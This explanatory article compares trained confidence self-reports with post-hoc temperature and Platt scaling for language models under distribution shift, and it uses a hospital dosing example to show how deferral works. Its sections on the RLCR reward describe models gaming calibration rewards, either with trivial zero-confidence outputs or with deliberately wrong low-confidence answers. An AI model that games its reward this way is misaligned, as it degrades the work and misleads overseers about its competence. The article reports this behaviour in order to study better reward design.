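# Trained self-reports and post-hoc calibration: which better signals that a language model is out of its depth?

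## Confidence, calibration and changes in the data

A language model can give each answer a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance the answer is right. People who deploy the model use this number to decide which answers to act on and which to pass to a person or another system (deferral). The raw number is often too high. Developers can train the model to give a better estimate (a trained self-report), or they can correct the number with a rule fitted on past results, without changing the model (post-hoc calibration). Both methods rely on a record of right and wrong answers, and new questions may not resemble the ones in that record.

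Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer nurses' questions about drug doses. The hospital tested the model on several hundred questions, all about adults, and then set a confidence threshold of 0.9. Answers at or above the threshold go straight to the nurse, and the rest go to a pharmacist. A nurse then asks about a newborn, and the model answers with confidence 0.95. The answer clears the threshold, but whoever oversees the system has to decide whether answers with that confidence are as likely to be correct for newborns as they were for adults.

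### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the observed rate of right answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the usual illustration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, $P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every $p$. This probability is taken over a population of questions, so a model is calibrated only with respect to a particular population. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers, Afrin and Shihab (2026) call the requirement "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge". The hospital's test results therefore apply only to adult doses.

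Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. A score can discriminate well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. In an invented example, three models give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, but with different confidence.

| | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
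|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 on all | 0.60 on all | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.95 on all | 0.85 on all | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Model C | 0.80 on four, 0.40 on two | 0.80 on one, 0.40 on three | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between the share right and the average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers in the bin:

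$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Model B's answers fall into two bins. The six answers at 0.95 are all right, a gap of 0.05, and the four at 0.85 are all wrong, a gap of 0.85. Its ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Model A's answers fall into a single bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE is zero. Model C's ECE is also zero, because four of its five answers at 0.80 are right and two of its five at 0.40 are right.

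AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the share of right-wrong answer pairs, 24 here, in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counted as half. For Model B, the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. For Model A, every pair is tied, which gives 0.5, the same as guessing. For Model C, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

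The Brier score responds to both. It is the mean of $(s - y)^2$, where $s$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Model B scores (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.85²)/10, or 0.29. This is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5, even though its ranking is perfect.

Model A matters when reading published results because a constant confidence that happens to equal the model's accuracy earns a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to defer. Afrin and Shihab make the Brier score and log loss their main outcomes partly to stop such a constant from looking strong. Real models come close to this. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven open models on school science questions. Gemma3-12B had a respectable-looking ECE of 0.068 but an AUROC of 0.509,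 which is close to chance. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to a stated confidence that hardly changed.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The two commonest correction rules work on the log-odds of a score, $\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which is zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number, and Platt scaling applies a slope and an offset:

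$$\text{temperature: } \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{Platt: } \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\big)$$

The 0.95 confidence on the newborn question has log-odds of ln 19, or about 2.94. Dividing by $T = 2$ gives 1.47, which corresponds to a corrected confidence of about 0.81. That is below the hospital's threshold, so the question would go to the pharmacist. A Platt rule with $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$ also halves the log-odds but then subtracts one, giving log-odds of 0.47 and a confidence of about 0.62.

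The offset in Platt scaling matters because temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5. A score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, which stays zero when divided by any temperature. If a model never gives a score below 0.5 and is wrong most of the time, temperature scaling can at best lower its scores towards 0.5. Shen's smallest models behaved like this. Gemma3-1B was right on about a quarter of the science questions, and its ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.262 under temperature scaling but to 0.030 under Platt scaling. Neither method can improve AUROC, because both keep the scores in the same order (as long as Platt's slope is positive).

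To fit either rule one needs answers that played no part in training the model, each marked right or wrong. The usual procedure searches for the $T$, or the pair $a$ and $b$, that gives these held-out answers the lowest average log loss,

$$-\big[\,y \ln q + (1-y)\ln(1-q)\,\big],$$

where $q$ is the corrected confidence. The loss grows without limit as a wrong answer's confidence approaches 1. The model's own weights stay as they are. Variants exist: Shen fitted on 200 questions per task and chose the temperature that minimised ECE directly.

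For Model B, the best single temperature is about 2.8, which lowers confidence to 0.74 on the right answers and only 0.65 on the wrong ones. Platt scaling can instead separate the two groups too sharply. Any cut between 0.85 and 0.95 separates right from wrong perfectly, so minimizing the plain log loss would drive the slope to infinity. The original method guards against this by softening the labels, as Lin, Lin and Weng explain in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*. With $N_+$ right and $N_-$ wrong examples, the target is $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$ for a right answer and $1/(N_- + 2)$ for a wrong one. For these ten answers, the targets are 7/8 and 1/6, and the fitted rule maps 0.95 to 0.875 and 0.85 to about 0.17.

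Platt (1999) developed the sigmoid fit for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is not a probability. Guo and colleagues simplified it to a single parameter for modern neural networks and called this version temperature scaling. They found that it often worked better than more flexible methods, and for one image classifier it reduced expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also assumed that the training, fitting and test data all come from the same distribution, which does not hold for the newborn question.

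When a model writes its confidence as text, the log-odds must be recovered from the stated number before a temperature is fitted. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) warns against feeding written probabilities straight into the softmax, the function that normally turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, because this flattens them before any correction and makes the fitted temperature too small. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) recovers the log-odds by treating a stated confidence $s$ as the pair $(s, 1-s)$. The model in that experiment was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers only. On medical examination questions, the best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed its stated confidences from a range of 0.5 to 1.0 into a range of 0.50 to 0.62. At that temperature, a stated 0.95 becomes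 0.52.

### Forms of self-report

Researchers obtain a model's estimate of its own correctness in several ways, and results for one form need not hold for another.

The most direct self-report is a written number, which a model can be prompted or trained to give. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then write a confidence between tags. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the probabilities the model assigns to each whole percentage from 0 to 100, and trains it to put the most weight on the one that matches how often it is right.

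P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a question and an answer it produced earlier, then ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The estimate is the probability the model assigns to "(A)", so the model doesn't need to write a number. The method needs no training, though one can also train a model on such prompts.

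P(IK), short for "I know", is an estimate, made before the model answers, of the probability that it will get a question right. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They tried having the model write a percentage in steps of ten, but settled on a value head, a small extra output that returns one number after the last word of the question. Unlike P(True), P(IK) is based on the question alone, so it cannot reflect a mistake in a particular answer.

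The remaining form uses two reserved tokens, symbols that developers add to the model's vocabulary for this one purpose. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, first run the model over a training set, then append a "confident" token to each right answer and an "unconfident" token to each wrong one, and fine-tune the model on the result. They block the training signal from the text of the wrong answers, so that the model learns to flag its mistakes without learning to repeat them. The confidence is the relative probability of the two tokens after a new answer:

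$$c = \frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident}) + P(\text{unconfident})}$$

With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, $c$ is 0.75. A score of this kind varies continuously, whereas written numbers come in steps.

Many studies also use the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, which is the usual input to scaling. This probability depends heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed on four datasets and changed only the text before them. When the answer followed the bare question, its probability had an average AUROC of 0.568. When it followed the prompt that had produced it, which also asked the model to state its confidence, the average was 0.757. The written confidence scored 0.702 throughout, so it did better than the token probability after the bare question and worse after the original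 prompt. Whether self-reports are better than raw probabilities therefore depends on the prompt used to measure the probabilities.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the source, the data on which someone trained or fitted a method, and the target, the data on which they use it. The standard classification starts from the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$, which one can factor in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out:

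$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

For confidence, $X$ is the question with its answer, and $Y$ is whether the answer is right.

Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. In winter the nurses ask more about antibiotics and less about painkillers, but the model gets each kind of question right as often as before.

Under label shift, the rate of right answers $P(Y)$ changes, but right and wrong answers each still resemble the earlier ones of their kind. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and gives a confidence of 0.95 on 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. An answer at 0.95 is then right with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.04), or about 0.92. If a ward with harder cases joins and the overall rate falls to 40%, that probability becomes 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or about 0.67. The odds of a right answer fall by a factor of six at every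 score. This is a constant shift in log-odds, so a new offset in the Platt formula would correct it exactly, if someone knew the new rate.

Under concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$, the distribution of correct answers given the question, changes. For example, a hospital may adopt a new dosing guideline. The questions, the model's answers and its confidence all stay the same, but some previously correct answers that the model gives with 0.95 confidence are now wrong.

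The relation between score and correctness can change even without concept shift, because different kinds of question can get the same score. Suppose that among answers scored 0.95, the model is right 90% of the time on adults and 50% on newborns. If 5% of those answers concern newborns, 88% are right overall. If the hospital opens a neonatal unit and the share rises to 80%, only 58% are right. This is a covariate shift, because the model's accuracy on each group hasn't changed. A scaling rule applies the same correction to every answer with the same score, so a method needs more information than the score to treat the two groups differently.

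### What each method takes as input

A scaling rule such as temperature or Platt scaling has one or two parameters and needs few labels. Its only input is the model's confidence score, so two questions with the same score get the same adjusted score, even if one is about an adult and the other is about a newborn.

An external correctness model is a separate trained model that takes in the question, and usually the answer as well, and predicts whether the answering model got it right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned an open model with eight billion parameters on the graded answers of eight different language models. Their predictor reads the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote it, and its confidence is the probability of the word "yes" when asked whether the response is correct. They also trained a version that reads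 only the question, an outside counterpart to P(IK). (They use "correctness model" more broadly, for any system that yields such a probability, scaling rules included.)

A trained self-report also draws on the question, but it comes from the model that gives the answer, so it could in principle use whatever that model computed along the way. Whether it does is an empirical question. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model trained on P(IK) may be learning how hard questions are in general rather than what it knows itself. The distinction between a self-report and an external model can also be unclear. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) training adjusts all the weights, so the estimate comes from an altered copy of the model whose answers supplied the labels. Damani and colleagues also test a probe, a simple linear classifier that is trained separately but takes the answering model's internal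 activations as input.

A method that takes the question as input can treat questions about newborns differently, but it has to learn from training examples, either directly or by generalizing from them, that those questions are harder.

The methods can be combined, because a scaling rule works on any score. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies temperature scaling, Platt scaling and two more flexible rules to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after training, both to confidence read from the model's output probabilities and to confidence that it writes out. Xiao and colleagues added a correction, fitted on 5% of the data, to their external correctness model. When that model judged Gemma3-27B's answers, the correction lowered ECE from 0.029 to 0.016 and left AUROC at 0.865.

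Experiments comparing all three methods are harder to find. Damani and colleagues' main comparison includes the trained self-report, separately trained classifiers, the probe, and the probability of the answer's words, but no scaling rule. Afrin and Shihab compare several scaling rules across eight domains, but they rescale scores that the models wrote when prompted, without any training to make them accurate.

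## The case for the model's own trained report

Researchers who favour training a model to state its own confidence argue that it can use information that arises while it works out an answer. On the newborn question, the model might give nearly equal probability to two doses, or fall back on an adult limit halfway through its reasoning. A scaling rule never receives this information, but a model that learns to judge its answers while learning to produce them could use it. Such signs aren't specific to one subject, so the judgement should carry over to new tasks. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) also object that separate correctness models duplicate knowledge the answering model already has and add computation to every answer.

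The main evidence comes from reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues released in July 2025 and published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. Earlier researchers had mostly trained self-reports by supervised learning on labelled answers. RLCR instead changes the reward in the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as well as a sound derivation, and a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting ignorance. "The models become more capable and more overconfident at the same time," Isha Puri, a lead author, said in MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026).

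### The reward

Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the confidence the model states. The RLCR reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A right answer at confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Both parts of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove follow from the last form. The penalty $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so an answer more likely to be right still gets a higher reward. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 when the stated confidence is 0.7, and 0.40 when it is 1.

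The squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. But used alone as a reward, it can teach a model to give wrong answers. When the reported confidence $q$ equals the true probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and wrong answers are easier to produce. When Damani and colleagues trained a model's whole output on this term alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, achieving a perfect Brier score with zero accuracy.

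Adding 1 for a correct answer removes this problem for the squared error but not for the log score, another proper scoring rule. With the log score, the expected reward at $q = p$ is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

With a log score and a bonus of 1 for correctness, a model that reports its true chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is 0.09 at $p = 0.7$ but −0.19 at $p = 0.5$. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns exactly 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 0.65 chance of being right. A larger bonus only moves this break-even point. If $S(q,c)$ is the penalty for stating confidence $q$ when correctness is $c$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the bonus has to be at least $S(p,1) - S(p,0)$ for every $p$. For the squared error this difference is $1 - 2p$, which never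 exceeds 1. For the log score it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer of −1 with confidence 0. When trained with the log score, it chose −1 almost every time, but when trained with the squared error, it kept predicting, with 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. The log score did much less harm on real questions. A model trained with it on HotpotQA questions reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% with the squared error.

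Even with the squared error, the incentive to try is weak on hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 more, on average, than a deliberate mistake. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) warns that calibration rewards may teach models to answer wrongly on purpose with low confidence. Rodriguez and Rohrbach saw similar behavior with a related reward when they weighted the confidence terms too heavily relative to accuracy.

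MIT News reported that the proof "guarantees" accurate and well-calibrated models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) more carefully describes it as an incentive. The result assumes that training finds the best possible policy, and it holds only on average over the training distribution. A hospital that trained its model on questions about adults therefore can't rely on the proof for questions about newborns, and would have to test whether the model's self-reports are still calibrated on them.

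### Results on unfamiliar datasets

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the appropriate level of confidence varied between questions. The model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence.

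They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on: TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (obscure facts), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), GPQA (graduate science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). They compared it with the original model and with a version of the original trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Both stated a confidence when prompted.

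The other comparison methods all scored the answers of the ordinarily trained model. Two were external classifiers, fine-tuned from the same Qwen base to predict correctness from the question and the worked solution. One minimised log loss and the other squared error. The remaining methods were a linear probe on the answering model's final-layer activations and the average probability of the words in the answer.

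| Confidence from | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six unfamiliar datasets | Brier score, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Classifier, log loss | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, squared error | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
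| Answer probability | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, every method trained to predict correctness has an ECE of 0.10 or less. The methods differ more on the unfamiliar datasets, where RLCR is best on all three measures. RLCR's accuracy is only slightly lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%), and it is higher on the unfamiliar datasets (56.2% against 53.9%).

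RLCR's calibration lead over the log-loss classifier is small, though, and depends on one dataset. On SimpleQA, where both answering models were right only about 12% of the time, RLCR had an ECE of 0.34 and the classifier 0.64. On the other five datasets, RLCR averaged 0.18 and the classifier 0.16. The squared-error classifier had an ECE of only 0.06 on SimpleQA, but 0.63 on GSM8K. RLCR's lead in ranking is more consistent, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.17 higher than the log-loss classifier's on all six datasets.

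An error of 0.21 is also large for anyone who wants to read the model's reported confidence as a probability. RLCR was right on 91% of CommonsenseQA questions, with an ECE of 0.30, and on 12% of SimpleQA questions, with an ECE of 0.34. With accuracy so near the ends of the scale, most of the error must be underconfidence on CommonsenseQA and overconfidence on SimpleQA. If all of it was, average confidence fell from about 0.61 on CommonsenseQA to 0.46 on SimpleQA, a drop of only about 15 percentage points when accuracy fell by 79. A hospital that used such a report might see confidence drop on newborn questions, but by far too little. Damani and colleagues themselves say that error on new domains is "often high in an absolute sense".

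They repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. For OLMo-2-7B, ECE on the unfamiliar datasets was 0.48 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.20 after RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.29 and 0.17, although calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.23. Neither run included a separate classifier, so the results favor RLCR over ordinary training but don't show how it compares with an external model.

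### Training on mathematics

RLCR's lead over the classifiers shrinks further when the training data is mathematics. Damani and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 problems with numerical answers and tested it on three mathematics datasets and five others. On mathematics, RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifiers ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. On the other five datasets, RLCR's ECE of 0.25 was slightly better than the squared-error classifier's 0.27, and both had a Brier score of 0.28.

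This comparison is somewhat unfair to RLCR, because a different classifier was better each time. The log-loss version was better after HotpotQA training but had an ECE of 0.33 after mathematics training, so someone choosing in advance would not have known which to pick. Still, a gap of 0.02 is weak evidence that a model's own report transfers better.

A variant of RLCR was better calibrated. The model trained on mathematics had tended to write generic analyses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 500 examples in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had analysed the solutions step by step. After reinforcement learning, this variant had an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.66 on the unfamiliar datasets. But its accuracy there was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 52.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

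The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, but also raised ECE to 0.21. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a formatting habit picked up from mathematics problems, which a user who saw only the calibration figures would have missed.

### Possible explanations

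Damani and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why RLCR carried over better than the classifiers. Writing an analysis may let the model reflect on its answer before giving a number. Reinforcement learning may make the report more robust, because the model's accuracy keeps changing during training and its confidence has to adjust. And a single model that both answers and reports its confidence may be able to use the internal representations that produced the answer, which is the argument this position starts from. None of their experiments isolates any of these causes, but some of the results help judge them.

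The clearest evidence comes from a test of the written analysis. The researchers ran both the RLCR model and the ordinary model with and without the analysis, and measured expected calibration error (ECE) on the unfamiliar datasets.

| | With written analysis | Without |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.39 | 0.46 |

The reward matters much more than the analysis, since RLCR without the analysis is well ahead of ordinary training with it. But RLCR's score without the analysis, 0.26, is slightly worse than the log-loss classifier's 0.24, so its calibration lead over that classifier depends on the analysis, which roughly doubles the length of the output. Part of the drop may come from the change of format, since the model was trained with the analysis but tested without it.

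The researchers also tested whether the analysis contains information that the solution lacks. They trained classifiers on the RLCR model's output, with the stated confidence removed, and compared them with classifiers trained on the ordinary model's output. On held-out questions of the HotpotQA type used in training, the analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It made little difference at 7 billion, perhaps because a classifier that large can find a solution's weak points without it.

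Another run by Damani and colleagues bears on shared representations. They took the finished model from ordinary reinforcement learning and trained only its analysis and confidence, leaving its reasoning and answers out of the reward. The same model still wrote both the answer and the report, so the report had access to the computation behind the answer. On the unfamiliar datasets its ECE was 0.25 and its AUROC 0.57, almost the same as the log-loss classifier's 0.24 and 0.58. If access to the computation were enough, this model should have beaten the classifier. The result fits the idea that learning to answer and learning to judge help each other when they happen together, but it also fits the researchers' suggestion that a model already trained to be overconfident is a poor place to start.

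### Rewarding Doubt

Training confidence after the model has answered gave better results in a different setting. In *Rewarding Doubt*, also published at ICLR 2026, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model answer first, hold that answer fixed, and reward only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score, but training doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes because it never rewards the choice of answer. They clip the confidence at 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the worst penalty to about −6.9 before rescaling.

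They trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and compared its trained report with a probe, a small neural network that predicts correctness from the model's activations. The two were about equally well calibrated on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.023 for the trained report and 0.019 for the probe. They then tested both on CommonsenseQA and on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions.

| | ECE, MedQA | AUROC, MedQA | ECE, CommonsenseQA | AUROC, CommonsenseQA |
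|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained report | 0.448 | 0.508 | 0.282 | 0.543 |
| Probe on activations | 0.210 | 0.551 | 0.482 | 0.537 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.115 | 0.665 | 0.293 | 0.639 |

The trained report beat the probe on both datasets, even though the probe takes the model's internal activations as input. Training improved the ranking on both datasets, as with RLCR, but it did not improve calibration on CommonsenseQA, where ECE was 0.282 before and 0.293 after. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did not compare against temperature or Platt scaling either.

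### Adding the missing scaling rule

Damani and colleagues include scaling rules in neither their main comparison nor their appendices. This is a serious gap, because the ordinary model's confidence was nearly always between 0.85 and 1, and scaling is best at lowering scores that are uniformly too high.

Their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how Platt scaling would have performed. The ordinary model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA, so it carried no information about which answers were right. A Platt rule fitted there could do little more than replace every score with the model's accuracy, 0.63. Stating 0.63 for every answer on the six unfamiliar datasets gives an average ECE of 0.24 and a Brier score of 0.26. This would have matched the better classifier on ECE and come within 0.03 of RLCR. RLCR would have led by 0.05 on the Brier score, which also reflects ranking.

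Rodriguez and Rohrbach have since run the comparison on the models that Damani and colleagues released. They fitted a Platt rule for each method on 500 HotpotQA or 1,000 mathematics training examples, then applied it unchanged to unfamiliar datasets.

| Training data | Confidence from, after Platt scaling | ECE, unfamiliar | Brier score, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.279 | 0.291 | 0.501 |
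| HotpotQA | Separate classifier | 0.301 | 0.320 | 0.583 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.677 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.257 | 0.283 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics | Separate classifier | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.546 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.257 | 0.278 | 0.615 |

When every method gets the same correction, RLCR's advantage in calibration shrinks to 0.005 for the model trained on HotpotQA and to zero for the one trained on mathematics. The ordinary model's correction was simple in effect, since a confidence of 0.75 on every answer would reproduce its HotpotQA scores almost exactly.

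The comparison is unfair to RLCR in one respect, because the Platt rule appears to have made its report worse. Before any correction, the same HotpotQA-trained model had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.21 on the same six datasets. The difference is probably due to how answers were marked. Damani and colleagues trained the model on HotpotQA answers marked by exact text match, which accepts about 62% of its answers on the test set. Rodriguez and Rohrbach used a language model as the judge, and it accepted about 86%. A rule fitted to the more lenient marks would raise the model's confidence, which was already too high on the harder unfamiliar datasets. A fairer test would compare RLCR's uncorrected report with a scaled ordinary model, using the same marking for both. The estimate above suggests an ECE of 0.21 for RLCR and about 0.24 for the ordinary model.

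Scaling cannot change how confidence scores rank answers, so the difference in ranking remained. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also measured the share of answers on the unfamiliar datasets that a user could accept while keeping errors among them to 5%. They used the correct answers to choose the best threshold for each dataset. For the models trained on HotpotQA, the share was 12.3% with RLCR, 6.0% with the classifier and zero with the ordinary model. RLCR is therefore more useful for deferral, although even with an ideal threshold nearly nine answers in ten would go to a person. Their own method raised the share to 23.6%. It rewards confidence relative to other answers, partly because RLCR's scores cluster on a few values. After mathematics training, it also had a lower ECE than the ordinary model, 0.221 against 0.257, with the same Platt correction on both.

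Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, found the same advantage in ranking with a close relative of the trained self-report. They applied a proper scoring rule to the probabilities a model gives to the answer options after its reasoning, and they temperature-scaled every method. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the ordinarily trained models put at least 0.99 confidence on more than 60% of their wrong answers before scaling, compared with about 1% or less when the scoring rule was squared error. Temperature scaling made the confidence values less extreme but left their order largely unchanged.

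The advantage carried over to two new tasks, with the temperature kept from the original task. Gao and colleagues measured the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged as a user accepts more of them. This average was lower for the trained report than for ordinary training with temperature scaling in all four combinations of model and task, by between 0.023 and 0.137. The models were small, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. On one of the new tasks, checking proposed solutions to arithmetic problems, the smaller model ranked its answers better but lost 4 percentage points in accuracy. Gao and colleagues also compared their own method with temperature-scaled RLCR, but decided on that comparison after seeing the training logs. Their method was ahead on MMLU-Pro and had mixed results on checking mathematics answers.

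## The case for calibrating from outside

Rodriguez and Rohrbach fitted each Platt rule once, on source data, and applied it unchanged to unfamiliar datasets. People who favor outside calibration would object that the rule can be refitted. It has two parameters, so a hospital with some graded answers about newborns can refit it in seconds, whereas a better self-report takes another training run. On this view, a trained report should be compared with an outside calibrator refitted on the new data.

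Outside calibration also doesn't change the answering model, so its answers stay as good as they were in testing. Calibration training can make answers worse. One of Damani and colleagues' models picked up a formatting habit during that training that lowered its accuracy by several points. A scaling rule is also easy to inspect. A temperature of 2 means that the model's log-odds were about twice as large as they should have been. An external correctness model is a large neural network and can't be interpreted this way.

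### One predictor for many models

Xiao and colleagues trained their external correctness model, a version of Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each record held about 10,000 graded answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 academic subjects. For comparison, they also trained a separate predictor on each model's record, with the same total amount of training. The shared predictor ranked answers better for all eight models, with an average AUROC of 0.866 against 0.825, and was about equally well calibrated.

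The predictor also worked on models whose answers were not in its training data. On answers from Phi-3-mini, it had an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.876, better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record (0.026 and 0.853). On Qwen3-32B, a stronger reasoning model, it did about as well as a predictor trained on that model's own record. An overseer could use such a predictor on a newly released model before anyone has graded that model's answers, at least for questions like those in MMLU.

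The predictor generalized less well to new questions than to new models. Xiao and colleagues applied the predictor trained on MMLU to Llama3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA.

| Confidence from | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), no training | 0.155 | 0.839 |
| Predictor trained on TriviaQA | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| Shared predictor trained on MMLU | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| The same, corrected on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.031 | 0.896 |

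The shared predictor ranked the answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were off by about 0.1. A correction fitted on 5% of the new dataset removed most of that error. Judging by the paper's data splits, that is about 700 graded answers, compared with about 10,000 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. The correction was a spline, a smooth curve somewhat more flexible than a Platt rule.

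These results suggest doing the work in two steps. A developer first trains a predictor to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. This takes tens of thousands of labels, but it can be done once, on whatever data is plentiful. The second step is to learn how often answers with a given score are right, which takes a few hundred labels for each new domain. More varied training does not remove the second step. When Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on MMLU and TriviaQA together, it ranked Llama3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers slightly better (AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.910), but its calibration got worse (ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.046).

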